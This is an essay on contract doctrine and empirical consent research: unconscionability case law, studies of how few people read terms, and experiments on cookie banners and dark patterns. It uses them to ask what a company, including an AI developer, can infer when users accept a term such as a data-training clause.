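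This rule governs what a company may infer from acceptance. When a company has seen a customer sign without knowing about a term, it must consider what the customer would have done had they known, based on whatever the company has reason to believe.

In 1975, the Iowa Supreme Court held that an insurer had to pay a business for a burglary that fell outside the policy's definition. The policy defined burglary as a break-in that left visible marks on the outside of the building, and the burglar had left none. The court relied on a related doctrine that protects customers' reasonable expectations, reasoning that an ordinary customer would expect the policy to cover the loss. Buying the policy was hardly a sign that the business wanted so narrow a definition.

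As written, however, section 211(3) excludes only terms that would have made the customer refuse the whole contract. By the earlier inequality, a user who values an AI assistant at $25 a month more than their outside option will knowingly accept a training term they would pay $24 a month to avoid, so the rule would leave that term in the contract.

Evidence that users dislike a term may therefore not be enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 730 turned training off when they could do so without giving anything up, but 990 accepted it when the alternative was to lose the assistant. If those 990 understood the offer, the company had good reason to believe both that they would knowingly agree to the term and that most of them did not want it. A developer who wants to know what users endorse should ask whether they would refuse the term if they could still keep the product.

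Some courts have moved partway towards that question. Arizona had produced about half of all the cases on section 211(3) by 1997. Hillman and Rachlinski report that its courts have relaxed the requirement that the customer would have refused the contract, and that they ask whether the customer reasonably expected the term. The courts also consider the customer's perspective, whereas the Restatement considers what the business had reason to believe. The Arizona approach can remove a surprising term that customers would have reluctantly accepted, but not an unwelcome term that everyone expects.

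### What courts require of a button

The ALI has since written a separate Restatement of Consumer Contracts. *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (Zipursky and Takhshid, 2025) summarises its 2022 draft as a trade in which consumers' assent to standard terms is sufficient by default, but courts get more scope to find particular terms unconscionable. This seems to fit how people use websites. It also lets a court hold that a user agreed without deciding whether the user knew or cared about the terms.

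Before enforcing a website's terms, American courts generally ask whether the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and whether the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied this test in February 2025 in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*. Katherine Chabolla had signed up for a trial of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, and later sued over renewal charges. The company argued that she had agreed to arbitration while moving through its sign-up pages, which linked to its terms of use. A divided court disagreed, partly because the wording on the pages did not make clear which click would count as agreement. In April, the same court also refused to enforce another website's arbitration terms, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*.

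Companies can avoid this result by using clickwrap with a clear notice. This is better evidence that a user knew there were terms, but hardly better evidence that the user knew what they said, since a person can tick a box without opening the link, and most people do not read such terms. A company that redesigns its sign-up page after *Chabolla* may gain a binding contract without learning any more about what its users want.

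### Unconscionability as a judgment about evidence

Procedural and substantive unfairness correspond roughly to the two parts of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio and the prior odds.

Procedural defects bring the likelihood ratio close to 1. If a company hides a term, people who would hate it sign as readily as people who would welcome it. The same happens when signers have no practical way to refuse. Harsh terms lower the prior odds that signers want them. Before seeing any signature, one would expect very few delivery drivers to want a clause that costs most of a year's income to use. Lord Hardwicke reasoned this way in a 1751 case that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Williams*, saying that a court could find fraud in the terms themselves when no one "in his senses and not under delusion" would accept them.

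The table applies the two likelihood ratios from the earlier example to an ordinary term, which 40% of people want, and a harsh one, which 2% want.

| | Ordinary term | Harsh term |
|---|---|---|
| Share who want it, before any evidence | 40% | 2% |
| Share among those who accept it as part of a take-it-or-leave-it offer (ratio 1.01) | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Share among those who leave it on when they could freely switch it off (ratio 9.5) | 86.4% | 16.2% |

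The multiplication leads to something like California's sliding scale. Suppose an observer wants at least even odds that a person who accepted a term endorsed it. Acceptance must then be 1.5 times as likely among endorsers as among others for the ordinary term, and 49 times as likely for the harsh term. The harsher the term, the better the process must be for acceptance to outweigh the initial doubt.

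The match is imperfect because the two elements affect each other. A very one-sided contract is a sign that something went wrong in the bargaining, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Williams*. Harshness can also make informed acceptance stronger evidence, because people who know about a harsh term and can easily refuse it will nearly always do so, and the few who accept probably have a reason. The likelihood ratio for the harsh term might then be far higher than 9.5.

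An outsider can also be wrong about which terms are harsh. According to the notes to the 1941 draft of the code, many clauses in common use were "utterly one-sided" but still fair, because they corrected a problem in the background law. Section 2-302 addresses this by letting the parties present evidence about the commercial context. A developer could similarly ask experienced users why they keep a setting that looks unattractive. Their answers might show that the developer had underestimated how likely users were to want it.

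### Enforceable terms that nobody wants

Courts presume that standard terms are enforceable unless the person who signed gives them a reason to decide otherwise. They don't base the decision on how likely it is that the signer wanted the term. Hillman and Rachlinski note that courts have generally been unwilling to strike out a term merely because it heavily favours the business and the business didn't point it out. Courts enforce many terms that customers don't want, so a company that wins a case about its terms can't cite the judgment as evidence that users support them.

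The law sets a lower standard than endorsement for sound reasons. Businesses need to know in advance which promises they can rely on, and a contract that bound only the customers who liked every clause would be of little use. Customers can also reasonably accept terms they dislike in exchange for a product they want. But a developer can drop an unpopular term without proving that it is unconscionable.

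A court may also refuse to enforce a term that the signer understood and wanted. In *Armendariz*, the California court held that an employer who requires arbitration of discrimination claims must pay the costs unique to arbitration, because employees can't waive their rights under the state's anti-discrimination law. The rule would apply even to an employee who had read the agreement carefully and was happy to share those costs. Justice Brown's opinion in the Uber case would also have invalidated the clause for reasons that don't depend on what Heller understood. When a court strikes out a term on such grounds, its decision is weak evidence of how many people wanted that term.

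Judges also see an unusual sample of acceptances. A case reaches court because something went badly wrong, as it did for Williams. The court then judges that one contract on the facts at the time of signing. A developer usually wants to know what all its users think now, including those for whom the term never mattered.

### Does the doctrine take away options?

Judge Danaher's dissent in *Williams* noted that many people on public assistance need credit, and that some shops lend to them at high risk and set their prices to match. If courts cancel the terms that protect those shops, the shops may stop lending, an objection that economists and lawyers have since developed. Danaher also asked whether the public should oversee how people on relief spend their money, since one person's luxury may be another's necessity.

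In the 1970s, the legal scholar Richard Epstein made the objection in economic terms, defending the clause that Williams had signed. Household goods often lose value faster than a buyer pays for them, so a stereo may be worth less than the debt on it. A store that can also claim earlier purchases runs less risk, and can ask for a smaller deposit or charge less. On this view, a poor customer might sensibly want the clause. Alan Schwartz, also writing in the 1970s, argued that a buyer's poverty is a bad reason to ban a term, because the ban leaves the buyer just as poor and removes one of the things they could have bought.

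Both arguments are sound but incomplete, and they identify a real drawback of judging terms by how they look. If removing a clause raises the price by *d*, customers for whom the clause costs less than *d* are worse off. But Williams's signature could not show whether she was such a customer. The arguments explain why someone might knowingly accept the clause, but they don't establish that she knew about it or that the store passed on any saving to her. Walker-Thomas could have produced good evidence by plainly explaining the clause and offering the stereo at two prices, one with the clause and one without.

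Epstein also did not defend every signed form. He accepted unconscionability as a way for courts to deal with fraud, pressure and incapacity that are hard to prove, and objected mainly to judges who strike out terms because they dislike the content. That objection supports looking at how agreement was obtained, which is also what makes a yes strong or weak evidence of what someone wants. The objection is less persuasive for a term such as Uber's arbitration fee. A driver could conceivably prefer slightly higher pay to a usable way of bringing claims, but the contract did not disclose the fee, so drivers could not compare the two.

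Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde also argued that people's mistakes about risk tend to be random, with some people worrying too much and others too little. If so, acceptance might still reflect opinion fairly well on average. Hillman and Rachlinski reply that people usually underestimate the risks they take voluntarily, and that businesses have more experience with contractual risks and get steady feedback on their mistakes. If customers mostly underestimate the risks, acceptance rates will exaggerate how content they are with the terms.

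Hillman and Rachlinski disagree both with critics who want courts to leave standard terms to the market and with those who want courts to presume such terms unenforceable. They think the first group trusts competition too much and the second would lose the real benefits of standard forms. How often courts need to intervene depends partly on how well competition protects customers who don't read the terms, which is partly an empirical question.

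### Small harms to many people

Zipursky and Takhshid want courts to protect consumers more, but they think unconscionability is the wrong tool because it depends on shocking injustice to the particular person in court. Most standard terms instead take a little from each of a very large number of people, and an occasional victory for one customer won't change that.

Their main example is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent and Liza Concepcion responded to an advertisement for a free mobile phone and had to pay $30.22 in tax on it. Their contract required arbitration and barred them from joining a class action. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $30. California's courts treated such bans as unconscionable when a standard contract was likely to produce small claims and customers alleged that the company had deliberately cheated large numbers of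 people. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule.

Federal law lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement on grounds that apply to any contract, including unconscionability. Zipursky and Takhshid think the Court reached the wrong result but was right that California's rule was about public policy. The argument for striking out the ban on class actions was that companies shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for small harms to many customers, not that the Concepcions' own bargain shocked the conscience. Zipursky and Takhshid want courts to give that reason openly, using their long-standing power to refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy. They warn that judges told to look for unconscionability typically enforce clauses that release a business from liability for injuries, which courts used to examine more broadly. They expect the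 Restatement of Consumer Contracts to make this worse by treating many different objections as claims of unconscionability, which is a demanding standard.

One reply is that the drafters of section 2-302 combined these objections on purpose. According to the official comment, the section was meant to let courts address unfairness directly, where they had previously strained the meaning of words or declared a clause contrary to public policy. Another reply is that the doctrine can sometimes reach mass contracts. Heller, for example, had a standard contract from Uber, and his suit concerned whether he and other drivers were employees. The label can also be defended on practical grounds because, as Zipursky and Takhshid acknowledge, the Concepcions' lawyers persuaded four of the nine justices and may have had no better argument.

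These replies help most when a term could ruin someone. Heller's clause would have cost him most of a year's income, which made the injustice easy to see in a single case. The harm from an AI product's terms is more often small, like the Concepcions' $30.22. Suppose a training term bothers each of ten million users as much as losing $2 a month would. The total harm is equivalent to $20 million a month, but a judge hearing one user's complaint would see a minor annoyance in an otherwise useful service and would almost certainly enforce the term. The company would then have ten million valid agreements to a term that all of those users would rather do without.

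## Do people read the terms, and does the market protect those who do not?

Many economists and some judges have believed that competition keeps standard terms reasonable, even though few customers read them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about a software licence, Judge Easterbrook wrote that competition among sellers, not judges revising contracts, protects consumers in a market economy. If that is right, people who click "I agree" without reading have usually agreed to reasonable terms.

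### The informed minority

The best-known argument for trusting the market is that a few careful buyers protect everyone else. Schwartz and Wilde set it out in 1979, building on earlier work about how bargain hunters keep prices down for people who don't shop around. Suppose some buyers of a computer program read its licence and go elsewhere if the terms are bad. The seller can't tell who they are, so it offers everyone the same licence. If losing those buyers would cost more than the bad terms would save, the seller offers good terms, and people who never read the licence get them too.

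People who read the terms can protect those who don't only if they understand the terms and are willing to leave over them, and a competitor offers something better. They must also want roughly what non-readers want. Readers who care about reselling software do little for non-readers who care about privacy. The seller must also be unable to treat readers and non-readers differently. If a company negotiates separate contracts with business customers, their lawyers may read everything without helping the people who sign up at home. Hillman and Rachlinski add that reading takes effort while its benefits go to everybody, so too few people are likely to do it.

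Even where the market protects people who don't read the terms, sellers learn which terms buyers like only from those who do read them, by seeing whether they stay or leave. Non-readers may get a good contract, but their acceptance gives the seller no evidence about whether they like its terms.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) considers how many readers it would take to make good terms as profitable as bad ones, by comparing what a seller would lose by driving readers away with what it would save. Suppose a program sells for $50, an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing, and better terms, such as a year of free support, would cost $10 per customer. Of 1,000 potential buyers, *R* read the licence and will refuse to buy if the terms are bad. The seller earns $40 × 1,000 = $40,000 with good terms and $50 × (1,000 − *R*) with bad ones. Good terms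 are at least as profitable only if *R* is 200 or more, or 20% of potential buyers.

The researchers got the same 20% when they used the price of software support to estimate the cost of better terms. An example by Schwartz and Wilde required between 20% and 30%. If only two buyers in 1,000 read the licence, the seller in the example makes $9,900 more with bad terms. The seller would offer better terms only if they cost at most ten cents per customer.

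### How many people read

In the 2014 version of their study, Bakos and colleagues tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

The 2009 version used a smaller sample but gives more detail. The records came from American households that had agreed to let a research company log every page they visited in January 2007. Bakos and colleagues counted a shopper as a reader if the licence stayed open for at least one second. The median reader at a software retailer spent about half a minute on it, although the average licence was almost 2,300 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers could also have learned about terms from consumer websites or the technology press, but in 148,552 visits to software companies, the researchers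 found only three shoppers who had looked at pages about licences on such sites.

For other settings, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research organisation, cites estimates from under 1% to about 20% for the share of people who open terms or privacy policies. Even the highest estimate only just reaches the 20% in the example, and people who open a document may not understand it. People also exaggerate how much they read when asked. In an early survey of more than 2,000 people, over 80% said they read privacy policies.

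The tracking study makes it very unlikely that an informed minority was protecting buyers of online software in 2007. That market was a good place to look for one, since comparing sellers online takes little effort and a licence determines what a buyer may do with a program. But the study doesn't show that the terms were bad, because something other than readers might have kept them reasonable. It also can't show how people behave now. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding terms, since finding them was easy. AI assistants can now reduce that effort by summarising contracts, but summaries protect other customers only if enough people ask for them and act on them.

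### Would it help to make terms more visible?

The American Law Institute has recommended that software sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the licence, partly in the hope of creating an informed minority. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) tested whether more people read the terms when they are more prominent, and whether reading them changes what people buy.

The study used records of 47,399 households visiting 81 software retailers. Some retailers made buyers click "I agree" beside a link to the licence. Others put the licence at least one click away from the pages a buyer would normally pass through. The table gives Marotta-Wurgler's figures for visits of at least five pages.

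| Where the licence was | Visits | Visits in which the shopper opened it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked beside a compulsory "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click from the path to purchase | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks away | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks away | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or more clicks away | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

More people opened the licence when it was easier to find, but the share stayed below 0.3% of these visits. A companion article, *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), looked at people who had started to pay. Of 205 who had to click "I agree", three opened the licence. Marotta-Wurgler estimated, averaging several ways of counting shoppers, that requiring a click adds one reader for every 278 shoppers.

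The few people who did read a licence were as likely to buy when it was one-sided as when it was fair. To measure one-sidedness, Marotta-Wurgler compared 23 common terms with the legal rules that apply when a contract does not cover the subject. A licence gained a point for each term better for the buyer than the legal rule and lost one for each term that was worse.

These readers may not have cared about the terms. Many clauses matter only if something unlikely happens, such as a lawsuit, and Marotta-Wurgler notes that ignoring them can be rational. Or the readers may not have understood the terms. The time they spent supports this explanation, since hardly anyone can judge 2,300 words of legal text in a minute. They may also have understood and disliked the terms but wanted the program enough to buy it anyway, as the inequality *c* ≤ *g* − *o* allows.

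The table also includes only 44 visits in which shoppers opened a licence, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect on purchases. It doesn't establish that buyers are indifferent to one-sided terms. A developer could test whether people are indifferent to a term or misunderstand it by explaining it in one sentence and seeing whether their choices change.

### What people accept without reading

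Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how bad a term could be before people noticed it. They asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. Participants could join at once, accepting the privacy policy unseen, or open the policy first. Everyone then saw the terms of service and had to agree or decline. One clause let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

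About 74% of the students skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds, and a median of 14, on terms of service that would take around 16 minutes to read. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, a group that tends to express more concern about privacy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted them.

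Because almost nobody wants to trade a child for a social media account, the clause roughly measures how often people accept terms they don't endorse, which was 93% of the time among the students. Even if everyone who endorses a term accepts it, the likelihood ratio of acceptance under these conditions is at most 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08. The same calculation for the older group gives 1.2. Both are close to the ratio of 1.01 in the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, although most of the students agreed because they hadn't noticed the term, not because they needed the product.

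The participants in the experiment had no need for NameDrop, and some of the older adults may have noticed the kidney clause and agreed because they knew no court would enforce it. But the artificial setting probably doesn't explain why so few people read the terms, since about a quarter of the students opened the privacy policy, far more than the share of real software shoppers who opened a licence.

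Students who declined the terms of service spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. This is another reason to give refusals more weight, since people who refuse are more likely to have looked at the terms.

### Why competition can make unread terms worse

Korobkin (2003), in *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability*, argued that competition tends to make terms worse if hardly anyone reads them. People can't weigh every feature of a product, so they compare a few that stand out, such as price, and ignore the others. Korobkin calls the features they compare "salient" and the rest "non-salient".

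In one of Korobkin's examples, a full warranty costs the seller $10 more than a limited one and is worth $15 more to buyers. If buyers pay attention to warranties, every seller will offer the full one. A seller that offered only the limited warranty and cut its price by $10 would lose its customers, because they would save $10 but give up something worth $15. If the full warranty were worth only $5 more to buyers, no seller would offer it. Buyers only need to be able to compare sellers, not negotiate with them, so the market can produce good terms even when every contract is a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

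Now suppose buyers compare prices but ignore warranties. A seller can switch to the limited warranty, cut its price by up to $10 and take customers from its rivals, who must do the same or lose business. Once all the sellers have switched and passed on the saving, each buyer pays $10 less but has given up coverage worth $15. Stronger competition speeds this up, because a seller that keeps the full warranty has to charge more for something its customers don't notice.

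The same could happen with AI assistants. If customers compare only subscription prices and the quality of answers, a company that pays for a fair way to settle disputes will struggle to recover the money. Customers would choose a rival's assistant because it was cheaper, and the rival could easily mistake that for approval of its arbitration clause.

Acceptance can therefore be evidence about one part of an offer but not another. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and few customers leave when the price rises to $25. Because customers saw the price, the company has learned that most of them will pay $25. If it adds an arbitration clause and nobody leaves, it has learned only that customers either didn't notice the clause or didn't object enough to leave. The reading studies suggest that most wouldn't have noticed.

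Korobkin wants courts to start by asking whether a significant number of buyers consider a term when they decide to buy. If so, courts can normally trust the market; otherwise, they should be suspicious of the term. A developer could apply the same test before treating acceptance as evidence of what users want. The answer can change, since a scandal may make buyers care about a term that nobody considered a year earlier.

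On this account, unread terms should sink towards the legal minimum, but the evidence is mixed. Bakos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Marotta-Wurgler examined 647 online software licences. Almost all were worse for buyers than the rules that would otherwise apply, but not all fell to the minimum. About three-quarters of the companies promised a period of free support, typically a year. Marotta-Wurgler also found that licences buyers could see only after paying were no more one-sided than those they could see beforehand. Sellers apparently were not using late disclosure to hide their worst terms, although they would have had no reason to if buyers ignored the licence either way.

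### Other reasons to trust the market

Some sellers evidently offer better terms than they need to, given how few customers read them. One possible reason is concern for their reputation, which even one reader can damage if that reader has an audience. In February 2009, a consumer website pointed out that Facebook had changed its terms of use to users' disadvantage. Major news organisations reported the story, and Facebook changed the terms again.

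Reputation is a weaker check on small companies, because journalists are seldom interested in their terms. The evidence that shoppers rely on reputation is also mixed. In the 2009 data, shoppers were less likely to open the licences of companies with higher revenue, which is consistent with trusting big names. But they were more likely to open the licences of companies listed on the stock market.

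A company can also try to keep customers from noticing a term. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, describes how AT&T tested the envelope, cover letter and contract it used to introduce an arbitration clause. According to Blasie, AT&T wanted to make sure customers would not read the clause. If so, the number who accepted it reflected how well the mailing worked and had little to do with what they thought of arbitration.

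Another defence is that companies often treat customers better than their contracts require. A shop might reserve the right to refuse all refunds but give one to any customer with a reasonable complaint. Customers who expect this may be right to ignore the contract, and what they accept in practice is the shop's usual conduct. But the company decides when to be generous, and it may be less generous when a claim is large or the customer is leaving anyway. Customers must also complain to benefit, and many don't.

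Companies also argue that harsh terms keep prices low. Epstein defended Walker-Thomas's credit terms on similar grounds. George Priest's 1981 study of 62 product warranties offers some evidence for the general idea. He argued that the warranties reflected whether the buyer or the seller was better able to prevent a loss or insure against it, rather than a bias towards sellers. If the buyer can avoid a risk more cheaply, both sides may prefer that the buyer bear it and pay less.

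But a lower price doesn't show that buyers got a good deal. In the warranty example, competition cut the price by $10 and left every buyer $5 worse off. Buyers could protect themselves if they knew what they were giving up, but Williams (2024), in *Market Testing Boilerplate*, points out that they may underestimate unlikely harms even when they have heard of a term. Williams also considers the possibility that people are happy to bear some small losses in return for a cheaper product, in which case the terms that worry lawyers may not worry customers.

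Williams proposes to find out by having the US Federal Trade Commission require companies to make certain terms optional, at a price. This would turn the earlier idea of selling a product with and without a term into a legal duty. The commission would have to watch the prices, because a company could set one so high that nobody would pay it. Williams expects the choice to make customers notice the term, which would deal with the problem Korobkin identified. The proposal would not help with the many minor terms that remained compulsory.

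### People who feel bound by what they never read

Reputation and generous treatment depend on customers complaining when something goes wrong. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that fine print discourages people from complaining, even when they have been cheated.

In four studies, people considered cases in which a seller lied about a product or service to make a sale, and the buyer signed, without reading it, a written contract that contradicted the lie. For example, a salesperson might promise that a customer can cancel at any time when the contract commits them for a year. People without legal training tended to think that the buyer had consented to the written terms and that a court would enforce them. They were wrong about the law, which does not treat every contract obtained by fraud as binding. People with legal training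 did not make the same mistake.

Whether the seller had lied made little difference to what laypeople thought a court would or should do. But when the fine print contradicted the seller's promise, they were less willing to take legal action, complain to the company or warn other people. Buyers had ignored the fine print when they signed, but later believed they had no right to object because of it.

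Participants were responding to described cases, and people who had lost their own money might be angrier and more persistent. The studies also concerned fraud, which is much worse than an unpopular setting or a clause about data. Still, if people feel bound by a contract the seller lied about, they seem likely to feel bound by one the seller didn't explain. Williams, citing earlier research, writes that most consumers believe standard terms bind them even when the terms are unenforceable in their state.

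A lack of complaints after users accept a term is therefore weak evidence that they are content with it. Users complain only if they discover the term, object to it, believe that complaining could help and think it worth the trouble.

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 users would object to a term if they knew about it. Thirty of them discover it, 15 of those assume they are bound by what they agreed to, and five of the other 15 complain. Of the 995 users who don't complain, 295 would object to the term. That is 29.6%, compared with 30% of all users, so knowing that a user hasn't complained barely changes how likely they are to object.

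Telling people about their rights helps to some extent. When Furth-Matzkin and Sommers informed participants about laws against deceiving consumers, their views of the fraudulent contracts changed, but many still felt that the written contract was the final word. Even a company that tells its users they are free to object may therefore hear from only some of the users who object. To find out what the rest of its users think, it would have to show them the term and ask.

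## How much do alternatives and presentation change what people accept?

Many European news sites, and later Facebook and Instagram, have asked visitors to either accept tracking for advertising or pay a fee. In a recent experiment on this practice, researchers asked people what they thought of data collection and recorded what they accepted with and without a free alternative.

### Two options or three

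Researchers showed 510 Austrians a realistic consent banner with either two or three options, assigned at random. Both groups could accept tracking or pay, and the three-option group could also use the site for free with advertising that did not rely on tracking. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody paid.

The *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025), commissioned by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, found that 21.4% of people agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data when asked for their opinion. When the only alternative was to pay, between 88% and 92% accepted tracking. When they could also choose advertising without tracking, about seven in ten chose it, and between 23% and 27.5% accepted tracking. The kind of website made no difference.

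The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows how little we can learn from a yes in the two-option group. Suppose everyone who agreed with data collection also accepted tracking, which makes acceptance as informative as it could be. The table applies this assumption to round acceptance rates of 90% and 25%.

| | Accept or pay | Accept, pay or see untracked advertising |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept tracking | 90% | 25% |
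| Acceptance among those who did not agree with data collection | 87% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance, at most | 1.15 | 22 |
| Share of accepters who agree with data collection, at most | 24% | 86% |

With two options, people who agree with data collection make up 21.4% of all participants and at most about 24% of those who accept. The figures for three options depend much more on the assumption about how many of the people who agreed with data collection also accepted tracking. If only half did, the ratio would fall from 22 to about 2.7, and people who agreed with data collection would make up 43% of accepters.

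noyb campaigns against these banners and had an interest in the result. Random assignment still makes it likely that the third option caused the difference between the groups. The opinion question is a rougher measure, since a person can dislike data collection in general and still think that a particular newspaper's offer is fair.

A more serious objection is that the third option, untracked advertising, is free to users but may earn the publisher less. With two options, users accept tracking if they would rather be tracked than pay the fee. With three, they switch to untracked advertising if they mind tracking at all. People who would accept tracking in the first case and switch in the second therefore mind it, but not enough to pay the fee. The experiment doesn't show whether avoiding tracking is worth more to them than tracking earns the publisher.

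That range is wide. *Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) estimates that a leading German publisher earns an average of €0.24 a month from advertising to a regular user it can track, and assumes that it would earn 18% less without tracking, a loss of about four cents. A Google lobbying paper on EU consent rules cites research that puts the difference at 50% to 60%, which would make the loss 12 to 14 cents. The average fee for avoiding both tracking and advertising was €3.24. Someone who would pay two cents to avoid tracking would make the same choices in the experiment as someone who would pay €3. If most people would pay only two cents, less than the publisher would lose, tracking is a reasonable way to fund a website. Researchers could find out by offering the third option at five, 15 or 50 cents, although a real website might spend more than that on processing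 the payment.

The two sides also disagree about how much publishers need the money. Google warns that lower consent rates would push sites to charge for access or close. noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* replies that only about 5% of newspaper and magazine revenue comes from advertising that uses personal data, and that charging users to refuse consent raises total revenue by less than 1%. That average includes printed newspapers and subscriptions, so it is weak evidence about a website funded entirely by advertising.

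### Consent rates on real websites

Acceptance is even higher when refusing costs money. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues obtained 17 months of browsing records from one of Germany's ten largest national news sites, where avoiding tracking cost about €4.25 a month before tax. On the last day, 99.06% of users who had made a choice had accepted tracking. Paying users read more, so tracked users accounted for a slightly smaller share of page views, 97.78%.

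These figures leave out people who saw the banner and left. There were probably few of them, because the researchers found no measurable fall in page views at seven German news publishers in the six weeks after each introduced a fee.

Campaigners often quote a higher figure, 99.9%. One source for it is the chief executive of contentpass, a German company that sells these banners, who gave it to Morel, Santos and colleagues for *Legitimate Interest is the New Consent* (2023). The 99% from the browsing records is better evidence, because the 99.9% is a vendor's statement about its own product. The difference matters more for refusals than for acceptances, because at 99% one visitor in 100 pays, while at 99.9% only one in 1,000 does.

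Participants in the Austrian experiment could choose the paid option without spending anything. Visitors to real websites have to open an account and start a subscription, which probably explains why fewer of them choose to pay. The experiment may therefore have understated how strongly a fee discourages refusal. Paying also doesn't always stop tracking. Morel and colleagues found 14 websites that still collected personal data from subscribers by default, on the legal ground of "legitimate interest".

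About 80% of visitors to real websites accept even when refusing is free, according to research that Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues cite. In the Austrian experiment, only about 25% accepted when they had a free alternative. Study participants probably pay more attention than people trying to read the news, and the free alternative was easy to see in the experiment but is harder to find on many real websites.

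### Ticked boxes and missing buttons

Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. In one experiment, the banner listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each. The researchers ticked all the boxes in advance for some visitors and left the optional ones empty for others. Among visitors who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when all the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239) when the optional boxes were empty.

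Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent banners, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 other websites. Acceptance was 98.84% when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. The websites chose their own designs, so this was not an experiment, but the pattern is the same.

Nearly everyone left the boxes as they found them. Both acceptance with ticked boxes and refusal with empty ones are therefore weak evidence of what visitors wanted, since a visitor may press "Submit" just to make the banner disappear. noyb uses the 0.16% as the low end of its estimate of how many people want to consent. That treats what people do under one default as their real opinion, which is the mistake noyb criticises publishers for making. Utz and colleagues found that a considerable number of visitors accepted cookies when the banner had equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons.

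Even a banner's position affects how many people respond to it. In a separate test, 37.1% of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. A website that treated silence as acceptance could raise its acceptance rate by moving the notice where more people ignore it.

Utz and colleagues also asked visitors what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 people who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the site, although they would have kept it. Another 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted, so they saw no point in declining. Few visitors took the survey, so the proportions may not be typical, but the answers show that an alternative affects people's choices only if they know about it and believe it is real.

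For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had forty people in the United States install a browser extension that inserted consent banners into their normal browsing. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though participants could still refuse on the next page. When the first page also listed the purposes of data collection or the companies involved, acceptance fell by 8 to 20 points.

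After seeing a chart of their answers, 11 participants disagreed to some degree that those answers matched their ideal settings. Some blamed the banners for getting in the way, and four people who had always accepted said they did it to make the window go away. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated. Nouwens and colleagues expect such people to understand consent banners better than average. If so, other users may be easier to steer.

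In 2019, the same team examined 680 popular British websites and found that only 12.6% made it as easy to reject all tracking as to accept it. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) cites newer research by Nouwens and others, which found that still fewer than 15% of the top 10,000 European websites had banners that fully complied with the law. Consent rates of around 80% partly reflect banners that make tracking harder to reject than to accept.

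Making a product harder to decline can also lead people to accept it. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. A control group could accept or decline with a simple click. A second group saw mild "dark patterns", designs that confuse or pressure users, such as a button that labelled acceptance as recommended. A third group had to get through several more screens before they could decline. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged them.

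In the control group, 11.3% of people accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% of those shown mild dark patterns and 41.9% of those shown aggressive ones. If everyone who would accept the plan in the control version would also accept it in the other two, these people account for 44% of acceptances in the mild group and 27% in the aggressive group, and the rest came from people who would have declined if declining had been easy.

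The aggressive version made many participants angry, but the mild version did not. A company that watched for complaints might therefore notice the problem with the aggressive version and miss the problem with the mild one. People with less education were also more susceptible to the mild version, so they accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra acceptances.

### Apple's two prompts

Apple requires other companies' apps to ask iPhone users for permission to "track" them. When Apple asks to personalise advertising in its own apps, it uses a different prompt, which describes the benefits and makes the option to agree more prominent. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two styles at random. The request appeared to come from Apple or from another well-known company, such as Nike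 or Facebook.

In response to the tracking prompt, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% for Apple's own style of prompt. The difference was even larger among people who said they liked personalised advertising, so the tracking prompt also put off some of the users most likely to want what it offered.

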